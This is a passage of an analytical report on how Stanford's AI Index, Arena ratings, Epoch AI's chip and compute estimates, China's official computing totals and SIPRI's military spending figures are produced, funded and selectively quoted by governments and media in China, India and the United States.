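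Stanford HAI's *AI Index* describes the project as independent and the institute as reliant on philanthropy. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), an unofficial summary of the report, lists the 2026 funders as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the analytics company Quid and the Indian technology company Infosys. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* (2021) records a $78,000 grant.

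American AI companies and a US government agency help fund the index, and a co-founder of Anthropic sits on the committee behind the report, which lists Anthropic's model first in a ranking. A suspicious official in Beijing could cite these ties as evidence of bias, but they are a poor reason to doubt the ranking because Stanford did not produce it.

Outside organisations supply much of the index's data. Stanford HAI thanks Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and others for their contributions. Epoch AI is the partner for the count of notable models, so a newspaper that credits that count to Stanford is relying on Epoch. The index also takes many test scores from the companies that built the models, and "assumes that company-reported results are accurate".

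### What a 2.7% lead means

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, using a method borrowed from chess. When Stanford exported the ratings in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of 1,464.

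That percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Arena could add the same number to every rating, and the percentage lead would change but the predictions would not, since they depend only on the difference between two ratings. On the standard chess scale, as on CAISI's, every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A 39-point lead therefore gives odds of about 1.25 to 1, so people should prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

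| Change to every rating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Lead in per cent | Claude's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

Some coverage made the confusion worse. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks" in May 2023. Those older figures are differences in test scores, so subtracting the 2.7% from them doesn't measure how much the gap narrowed.

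The 56% is meaningful, but it measures users' preferences, which Stanford HAI cautions may not match correctness. Voters may favour longer answers or a particular style. Stanford HAI also reports Singh and colleagues' (2025) argument that companies can test variants of a model outside the public record, which would bias the rankings, and that companies with more Arena data can tune their models to do well there. Arena is also poor at showing differences on hard problems, because two models that both handle an everyday request well will split the vote. V4 looked almost level with the American models on CAISI's easier tests for a similar reason.

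Arena's ratings also put the leading American companies close together. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points, 22 behind Anthropic's and 17 ahead of ByteDance's. If gaps this small mean that China has caught up, they also mean that the choice between the top American models hardly matters.

### How Chinese publications used it

Xinhua, China's state news agency, emphasised other findings. Its *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), which a Chinese government website carried, opened with China's lead in publications, citations, patents and industrial robots. In Stanford's summary, the sentence reporting that lead first says that the United States still produces more top models and higher-impact patents. Xinhua moved the American findings to its fifth paragraph, where it added that the United States outspends every other country on AI. It mentioned the narrowing gap between models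 but not the 2.7% figure.

China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, attached more importance to the gap. Cheng (2026), in *Report affirms China's AI rise*, wrote that China's progress marked the end of America's "long-assumed" lead in AI. Cheng also reported that the United States had produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30, and had invested 23 times as much private money. The article presented the American spending as a sign that money no longer buys a decisive advantage, making a figure that is unflattering to China seem favorable.

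Stanford HAI warned that the private figures, $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, probably understate China's total spending because they leave out the state's guidance funds. Cheng referred only to China's "disclosed total", which matters because China's models look more impressive when its spending looks smaller.

Cheng also claimed "a growing dominance in high-impact papers" for China. China had gained ground but was still behind. According to the same article, American institutions had 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and Chinese institutions had 41.

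*From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, treated the index more thoroughly. It gave the 2.7%, the count of models and the investment gap, and drew attention to the footnote on guidance funds. According to the footnote, these funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, this would be almost $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's private total would cut the American advantage from 23 times to about 14. This is only a rough indication of how much the choice of figures matters, because the real spending was probably uneven and the American total also leaves out government money.

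The Fudan analysis is less careful with the performance gap. It warned that existing benchmarks can no longer separate the best models, then used a narrow gap on one such measure to conclude that the two countries had "reached comparable levels in frontier capabilities". It also wrongly listed OpenAI, reportedly a funder, among the institutions represented on the steering committee. The centre offered the companies' involvement as a sign of the report's authority, but an analyst who disliked the findings could have cited it as evidence of bias.

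Caixin, a Chinese business news group, led its article *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) with much the same finding as the Western outlet The Next Web. *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026), in the American outlet Futurism, went further than any of the Chinese publications.

| Publication | Opened with | 2.7% gap | 50 models to 30 | Warning about Chinese state funding |
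|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | China's lead in papers, patents and robots | No | In words only | No |
| Cheng (China Daily) | China catching up despite lower investment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fudan University | A description of the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Next Web | The closing gap and American spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wilkins (Futurism) | China taking the lead | Yes | No | No |

Stanford itself made the closing gap a headline, so a Chinese journalist who repeated it was not necessarily looking for good news. The order of Xinhua's article and China Daily's omission of state funding are better evidence of selective reporting. But Wilkins left out the same warning in an American publication, and he had no need to please the Chinese government. Some of the distortion probably comes from journalists' ordinary preference for a dramatic contrast.

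### India's argument at Davos

India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used a Stanford ranking to reject a less flattering description of his country. On 20 January 2026 he joined a World Economic Forum panel with Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), Georgieva presented the IMF's AI preparedness index and divided countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen, and those that wonder what is happening.

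Accounts differ on who placed India in the second group. NDTV's *India In First Group Of AI Powers* and Mint's *Ashwini Vaishnaw rebuts IMF chief's remark calling India 'Second-Tier AI Power'* (2026) attribute the label to Georgieva. Hindustan Times' *India in first league of AI nations* gives a more detailed account, in which Georgieva named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three and said India ranked relatively high, and the phrase "second grouping" came up in a question to Vaishnaw. If that account is right, Vaishnaw was disputing a harsher judgment than the IMF had made.

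Vaishnaw replied that he did not know the IMF's criteria, that Stanford ranked India third for AI penetration, preparedness and talent, and that India was "clearly in the first group". In NDTV's version, he also corrected himself on talent: "Actually on AI talent, it is number two."

India's third place comes from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a ranking of countries that accompanies the annual report. It combines 42 indicators, including research, infrastructure, policy and public opinion. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. According to NDTV, the ranking used 2024 data, and India had risen from seventh the year before. Vaishnaw described the ranking as one of "preparedness", but the tool assesses competitiveness.

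India's third place does not by itself show which group it belongs to. India was 15 points behind China, which was 42 points behind the United States. Dividing the top three at the largest gap would put the United States alone in the first group and China and India in the second. NDTV also notes that the Stanford study found India still behind both countries in investment and cutting-edge development.

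The Indian government had been using the ranking before Davos. In December 2025 its press office, the Press Information Bureau, presented it as proof that India was the "world's third most AI-competitive nation". In February 2026 the bureau included it in a document on training and jobs, among national indicators of skills and talent, alongside Stanford's figure of about 33% annual growth in AI hiring. That document came a little closer to policy than a remark on a panel, but it used the numbers to show success, which a government can do without making any decision that depends on their accuracy.

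Vaishnaw's ministry had already received a question about a less welcome ranking. *AI Preparedness Index* (2024), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, records that two members of parliament asked in November 2024 whether India stood 80th of 174 countries on an AI preparedness index and how the government had reacted. They did not name the IMF, but the index they described appears to be the IMF's. Their question listed the four areas it covered: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal framework. Fourteen months later Vaishnaw told Georgieva that he did not know the criteria, though he may have meant only that he did not know how she had sorted countries into groups.

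### University authorship or a flattering result

Vaishnaw preferred the ranking from Stanford, an American university, to the IMF's. That would be odd if governments mainly wanted a source they thought fair, because India is a member of the IMF and has a say in running it, but has no say in Stanford's index. Stanford ranked India higher, which fits the view that governments quote the figures that flatter them. But the two sources differed in authorship as well as result, so one exchange cannot show which of these explains his choice.

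Chinese institutions also quote Americans outside universities when the message suits them. In the same article on the index, Cheng cited the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the American lead might be as narrow as three to six months. Bessent serves in an administration whose security agencies Beijing accuses of inventing charges against Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry also cited American start-ups that wanted to keep using Chinese models. A figure therefore does not need to come from a university to be quoted in China, and a welcome result seems to matter more.

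A flattering number from Stanford is still much more useful to India and China than one from an obscure consultancy would be. Vaishnaw referred to "Stanford" and not to the Vibrancy Tool, which few people in the room would have known. Chinese state media can quote a Stanford report without appearing to endorse the US government.

A government would have to accept a Stanford figure that hurt it to show that the university's name can persuade on its own. The closest examples come from China. Xinhua conceded that America makes more top models, and China Daily printed the count of 50 to 30. Fudan University reported that the United States had released 1,618 models over the years to China's 849 and remained the main destination for top researchers. These are real concessions, but they were easy to make in reports whose main message was that China had caught up. They also come from state media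 and a university centre, and no ministry relied on them to make a decision.

Russia would be a harder test of the index's reputation. None of the report's fifteen main findings mentions Russia, and the 2.7% figure compares two other countries, so Moscow cannot quote them to advertise a Russian success. If a Russian ministry used the index to argue that Russia was behind and needed more money, that would be good evidence that it trusted the numbers. A dismissal would be much weaker evidence of distrust, since Russian officials might favour a domestic ranking simply because it covered Russian-language models better.

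One argument in the Fudan analysis is hard to explain as flattery. It warned that governments are losing the technical ability to oversee the most advanced AI, because companies disclose less and the standard tests have become too easy. It proposed reliable assessment of frontier models as one of the few subjects on which China, the United States and Europe could substantially agree.

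## Private American estimates and China's own compute figures

Epoch AI counts notable models for Stanford's index and also estimates how much compute each country has. The compute estimates would matter more in a negotiation over limits on AI, but they are harder to check than test scores because only Nvidia and Huawei know exactly how many chips they have sold.

### From a technical paper to a training estimate

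Epoch estimates the compute used to train a model from what the developer has published. If the developer gives the model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and then by six, because training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of the six run the model forward and four work out how to correct it. If the developer describes its hardware instead, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by their running time and top speed, then reduces the result because chips rarely reach that speed.

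DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) has enough detail to estimate the training compute in two ways. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reported 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed the chips would have done 1.0 × 10^25 operations, so the two estimates agree if the chips averaged a third of their top speed, which is plausible. This check would catch a careless error but not a consistent set of invented numbers.

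Most developers publish less. In *Hugging Face's AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, audited the 4,000 most downloaded ones and found that hardware choices varied widely and developers disclosed little about them. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some closed models, such as GPT-4o, from benchmark scores, and called the results more speculative than most of its estimates.

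Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute behind leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 times for models from elsewhere. At the Chinese growth rate, Chinese developers would have needed two years to reach the level others had already reached. A different trend line, which fitted the Chinese data better on one standard measure, reduced this estimate to a year and a half. Epoch also warned that it might have missed more Chinese models than others, because its staff find it harder to search Chinese-language sources.

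### Counting a country's chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells from the revenue the company reports from AI computing each quarter. It divides that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export rules. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At about $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips. Each has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, so together they equal roughly 220,000 H100s.

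Epoch AI can check its method against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It published the mismatch and listed possible causes, but did not resolve it. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% below Huang's figure, which is a small error by the standards of this subject.

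Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is less open about its sales, so Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts. Epoch AI bases its 2026 forecast on the supply of fast memory, which it considers the main limit on Huawei's production. It adds up the memory that Huawei could buy in China, has stockpiled or could smuggle in, and concludes that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips. A forecast based on processor manufacturing capacity could be much higher. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they made nothing else, but those processors would be of little use without memory.

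Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the count. Epoch AI listed indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then guessed what share of smuggling becomes public, with a middle value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, and allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived. Separately, it estimated how many chips dealers inside China were selling. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% interval ran from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

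Trade records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The larger figure comes from China's own customs service, so a Chinese official who disputed the conclusion would have to explain that figure another way.

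Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Beijing could easily check the Huawei figure by asking the company.

### Epoch's figures for China

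Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records and Chinese production that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the first counts compute by owner and the second by location, and the second may include chips that reached China through other countries.

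The smuggling report implies that China had bought legally or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because the alleged 300,000 equal about a quarter of that amount. Adding the 660,000 smuggled ones that Epoch estimates brings the total in China to about 1.9 million at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's margins of error.

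### What 1,882 exaflops means

China publishes its own total. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, said the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.

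The South China Morning Post compared this with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The Star ran a version of the article under the headline *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), which treated the difference as possible hidden capacity. The article itself was more careful, explaining that the Top500 uses a more demanding kind of calculation and that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. By the Top500's standard, the official total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops. That is still several hundred times China's listed capacity, but the ranking only includes machines whose owners enter them.

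The kind of calculation matters because computers process numbers stored with fewer digits much faster, though less exactly, and AI tolerates the loss of precision well. The Top500 uses 64-bit numbers, while the Chinese total uses 16-bit numbers, or half precision, according to CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster. The table converts 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882,000 petaflops, using the H100's top speed at each precision.

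| If the total counts | One H100 runs at about | 1,882 exaflops equals |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculations | 2 petaflops | 0.95 million H100s |
| 16-bit calculations | 1 petaflop | 1.9 million H100s |
| 32-bit calculations | 0.067 petaflops | 28 million H100s |
| 64-bit calculations | 0.034 petaflops | 55 million H100s |

The last two rows are impossible if Epoch is even roughly right that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. This supports CGTN's label, though some places may still have used 8-bit speeds. Epoch defines its H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so converting by 16-bit speed would give a similar total.

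Readers who ignore numerical precision can also misjudge China's progress against its own plans. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, notes that Beijing's earlier target of 300 exaflops by 2025 was based on 32-bit calculations. China reported 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which looks like five times the target, but the two figures use different units.

### How the counts compare

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up every source of Chinese compute it could find and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributed about 460,000 of these to legal imports, 452,000 to smuggling and 904,000 to Chinese manufacturers. The remaining million or so were chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

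The table lists these results beside the Chinese figure for the end of 2025. That figure comes from the National Data Administration's annual report, as described in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*.

| Count | What it covers | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips bought legally or made in China | 1.2 |
| National Data Administration | AI computing facilities in China | 1.6 |
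| ChinaTalk | All chips inside China | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI | All chips inside China | 1.9 |
| ChinaTalk | Chips inside China and rented abroad | 2.8 |

The Chinese government's count of AI compute inside China is within about 20% of the American estimates. A Chinese official can therefore accept the rough size of Epoch's estimate without trusting Epoch. The agreement could still be partly luck, for example if Chinese officials miss smuggled chips in private hands but include older equipment that the Americans leave out.

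ChinaTalk's total depends partly on Epoch's work. It uses Epoch's unit and Epoch's counts of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, which make up nearly two-thirds of the chips ChinaTalk counts inside China. Both also drew on the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to estimate smuggling. A second ChinaTalk writer provided a better check by estimating the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and ChinaTalk says the two writers compared notes only after finishing.

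Counts of computing power differ even within China. The American market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies 1,371 exaflops for 2025, 14% less than the official total. An earlier Chinese index, translated in CSET's *China Compute Index 2022*, gave 140 exaflops for 2021 when it counted infrastructure and 202 when it counted devices.

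The official series has also changed in ways that are hard to reconcile with chip deliveries. It reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). By the end of September it was 2,592, 146% more than a year earlier, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. That implies a total of about 1,050 in September 2025, so the total must have risen by some 540 exaflops in the last three months of that year, more than in any quarter since. Several large sites may have opened at once, but officials could also have broadened what they count.

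China's official total grew by about 1,000 exaflops, or a million H100-equivalents, between December 2025 and September 2026. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will make 880,000 in a year, which is about 660,000 in nine months at an even pace. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and legal imports could have supplied the remaining 300,000 or more. If they did not, either Epoch's forecast is too low or part of the official growth is older equipment.

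### Rented, idle and overrated chips

Even people counting honestly would probably disagree most about rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent one million chips abroad, but the number could be as low as 600,000 or as high as 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". Many of these chips are in Southeast Asia, where companies such as ByteDance use large data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's supercomputer data, also warns that a machine's location does not establish who uses it. Beijing could fairly leave these chips out because they are outside its territory and Washington might cut off access. An American official assessing what Chinese companies can train would want to include them.

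Idle capacity affects the comparison too. Xinhua put the utilization rate of China's computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, counting all computing and not just AI. If that rate applied to AI, about 1,560 of the 2,185 exaflops would be in use. The government's national platform could schedule only 110 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, which is about 7% of the total.

Top speed is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. The H20 looks weak in H100-equivalents, but it moves data quickly and is very good at running finished models. ChinaTalk suggests it may even beat the H100 at this. By contrast, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to leave more of their speed unused because their software is less mature. A treaty that limited compute in H100-equivalents would therefore favour a country whose chips do more than their rated speed suggests.

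### How Epoch looks from Beijing

A Chinese official who wanted to discredit Epoch AI could start with its donors. Epoch's *Our Funding* lists nearly $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, an American foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. That is about 95% of the funding listed on the page, which omits gifts under $70,000. Coefficient Giving's total includes $2.74 million for tracking data centres. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to keep its lead over China, gave a smaller amount.

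Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the British government and the EU AI Office, and none of the clients it names is Chinese. It also owns shares in semiconductor and AI companies. Epoch's *What is Epoch?* says that the organisation has delivered private reports to clients and describes it as running an "open-source intelligence program", meaning that it collects public information. The phrase is standard among researchers, but it would not reassure Chinese officials.

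The most damaging episode concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned it. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's role. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying.

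Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, while Epoch kept a separate set for checking. This doesn't show that the score was false, but Epoch had accepted secrecy terms from an American company whose models it was testing, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether it had accepted other such terms.

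American users of Epoch's data add to the suspicion. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using the data to check whether sales of Nvidia's H200 to China meet Washington's condition that they not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. After using Epoch's counts, ChinaTalk called for rules that would help the United States "monitor our adversary", including identity checks on customers who rent chips. Epoch also built on smuggling research by CNAS, a think tank whose *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling significantly undermines American controls. The Federal Reserve (2026) has used Epoch's data for a less pointed purpose, comparing countries' AI computing, and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

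Epoch AI replies that it does not lobby or recommend policies. For instance, it might estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover without saying whether the rule was wise. It says it seeks contracts that let it publish freely whatever the funder thinks, and it has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. That commitment addresses what went wrong with FrontierMath, though OpenAI remains a client and paid for an audit of the benchmark in 2026.

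Epoch AI's better safeguard is publishing much of its data, code and reasoning. A Chinese researcher who thinks $12,000 is the wrong price for an H20 can change it and see how the total changes. Nobody can do that with a classified estimate, and few can do it with CAISI's secret tests. Publication does not help with inputs that are themselves guesses, such as the share of smuggling that is detected.

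It is also unclear which way Epoch would lean if it were biased. Its low estimate for Huawei makes American export controls look effective, but its smuggling estimate makes them look less so. Supporters of tighter controls can use both estimates, but so can Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China and can argue that smugglers are supplying the market anyway.

### METR

METR measures capability by timing skilled people on mostly software tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve relating an agent's success to how long the tasks take people, and reports the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. It relies on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though some have given it free access and computing credits. It also depends on AI companies to let it test their models before release.

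METR also evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in mid-2025, and judged that DeepSeek's latest were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. That implies a lag of half a year or a little more, close to CAISI's later estimate of eight months. METR keeps many of its tasks private to avoid contamination, so a Chinese laboratory would find this result about as hard to check as one from PortBench.

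### Chinese users and Chinese developers

Chinese publications have used Epoch's work indirectly, by repeating the count of notable models from Stanford's report. This is weak evidence that they trust Epoch, because an author who copies Stanford's number may not have considered where Stanford got it. Global Times reported the joint forecast by IDC and Inspur directly, and identified IDC as an American firm. That was probably easier because Inspur is Chinese and the forecast was for rapid growth.

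Chinese developers can check the American estimates because they know how many chips they can get. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge partly to having less compute than the developers of leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research.

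These statements deserve some weight because a company does not gain customers by saying that it is short of chips. But a shortage also excuses a weaker model. Epoch AI reports that Beijing itself restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, so a developer that wanted permission to buy Nvidia chips had reason to complain in public. The statements support Epoch's view that Chinese companies have far less compute than their American rivals, but they cannot show whether China has 5% of the world's total or 15%.

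Developers' disclosures about their hardware support the same conclusion. Hugging Face's audit found only one notable laboratory, China's Zhipu AI, that had documented training a model on Huawei chips. The list may be incomplete. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek said that it had optimized V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that the chips had done some of the training. However, Huawei did not say which stages of training had used its chips.

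Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a bolder claim by one of the company's executives, who said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, so one would expect it to say this. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more modest in June 2025, when he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's best chip was still a generation behind America's but that Huawei could make up for this by linking many chips together. Epoch AI thinks the gap between individual chips is wider, at about four years, but agrees that large linked systems are arguably where Huawei competes best.

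## SIPRI: a national institute that rivals cite

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates military budgets, arms transfers and nuclear arsenals from open sources, as Epoch AI does for AI chips. A Chinese official can attack Epoch's estimates by pointing to its American donors, and could attack SIPRI's by pointing to the Western governments that pay for most of its work. But a Russian state institute helped to translate SIPRI's yearbook for many years, and Chinese state media quote its figures to criticize Washington.

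### A Swedish foundation with a foreign board

In 1964 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, proposed a peace research institute to commemorate Sweden's 150 years of unbroken peace, according to SIPRI. A commission under Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, recommended that it concentrate on armaments and arms control. The Swedish parliament set up the institute on 1 July 1966 as an independent foundation.

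Sweden belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact, so neither side in the cold war could dismiss SIPRI as easily as it could an institute in Washington or Moscow. But a Swedish government commission found in 1994 that the country had secretly prepared to receive Western military help if it was attacked, so SIPRI's early standing rested partly on Sweden appearing more neutral than it was.

No foreign government has a vote in SIPRI, which is not an international organisation. Under SIPRI's *Statutes*, the Swedish government appoints the governing board's chair and seven to nine other members for terms of up to five years, renewable once. The existing board, the researchers and the staff unions nominate the candidates. The government also appoints the two auditors. The board chooses the director, who attends its meetings without a vote.

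Board members serve as individuals. Two stepped down in 2021 when they took senior government posts, one as Algeria's foreign minister and the other in Norway, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report 2021*. The chair, Stefan Löfven, was Sweden's prime minister until 2021. SIPRI's *Governing Board* shows that by mid-2026 the other members included a Jordanian former UN human rights chief, a Ghanaian diplomat and two Americans, one of whom had worked for the US National Security Council and the other for the Chinese company Alibaba. No member came from a Chinese or Russian state institution, and the Indian and Singaporean members of the 2025 board had left.

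### Who pays

The Swedish parliament's core grant to SIPRI has stayed at SEK 28.4 million a year since 2018, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). According to its *Annual Review 2025* (2026), the grant made up a quarter of the institute's income of SEK 112.6 million in 2025. Researchers raise most of the rest project by project. In 2024 Swedish agencies gave SEK 19.0 million for projects and other governments gave SEK 22.4 million, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2024*. Sweden's core grant and project funding together made up about 45% of that year's income.

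According to SIPRI, the Chinese embassy gave it SEK 1.37 million (about $150,000) in 2020, roughly as much as the US State Department and USAID gave together. SIPRI's donor list for 2023 contains no Chinese or Russian government body, but it includes USAID, the Australian defence department and Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense. Taiwan gave only SEK 177,000, less than 0.2% of SIPRI's income, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and even that sum would probably be enough for a critic there to question SIPRI's independence.

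The Swedish foreign ministry gives SIPRI a separate strategic grant, which it cut from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to SEK 15 million in 2024. SIPRI lost money in 2023 and 2024. The government then added SEK 14 million for 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). The ministry's power to cut and raise the grant gives it some leverage over the institute, even if it never uses that leverage.

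### How SIPRI counts China's military spending

SIPRI counts military spending by its purpose, whichever ministry pays. Its definition covers the armed forces, military pensions, research, construction, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations, but not civil defence. The institute uses published budgets, its own questionnaires to governments, and the reports that states file with the United Nations.

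For 2024 SIPRI estimated China's military spending at $314 billion. Beijing's defence budget for that year was about 1.67 trillion yuan, or $231 billion at the market exchange rate, so SIPRI's figure is a little over a third higher. The main additions are items that China pays for under other headings:

- the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same command as the army
- the coast guard
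- pay for retired and demobilised soldiers
- military research and construction outside the defence budget

A Chinese official who objects to the total can object to a particular item. Two governments could settle whether a coast guard is military by agreeing on a definition, but only Beijing knows how much of China's research money goes to weapons, so SIPRI has to infer that amount from partial data.

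SIPRI has also revised its estimates in China's favour. In 2021 two of its researchers, Nan Tian and Fei Su, changed the method, which lowered the estimate for 2019 from $261 billion to $240 billion. An institute that wanted to exaggerate the Chinese threat would have had little reason to publish that revision. SIPRI's figure for 2024 is too high for Beijing, but it is below the Pentagon's estimate of $330 billion to $450 billion.

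Economists have criticised the figures mainly over prices. SIPRI converts yuan to dollars at market rates, but soldiers and locally built ships cost less in China than in the United States. Peter Robertson, an Australian economist, has argued that such totals understate what China's money buys. SIPRI replies that the usual purchasing-power corrections reflect prices across the whole economy, so nobody can be sure that they fit military goods. Both points are fair, so the dollar figure is better for following China's spending over time than for comparing its forces with America's.

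The method also needs governments to publish meaningful figures. The Soviet Union reported a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles a year until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev disclosed that the real figure was 77 billion. Nobody could have recovered the missing 57 billion by applying published rules to the official budget.

### Why arms transfers are not in dollars

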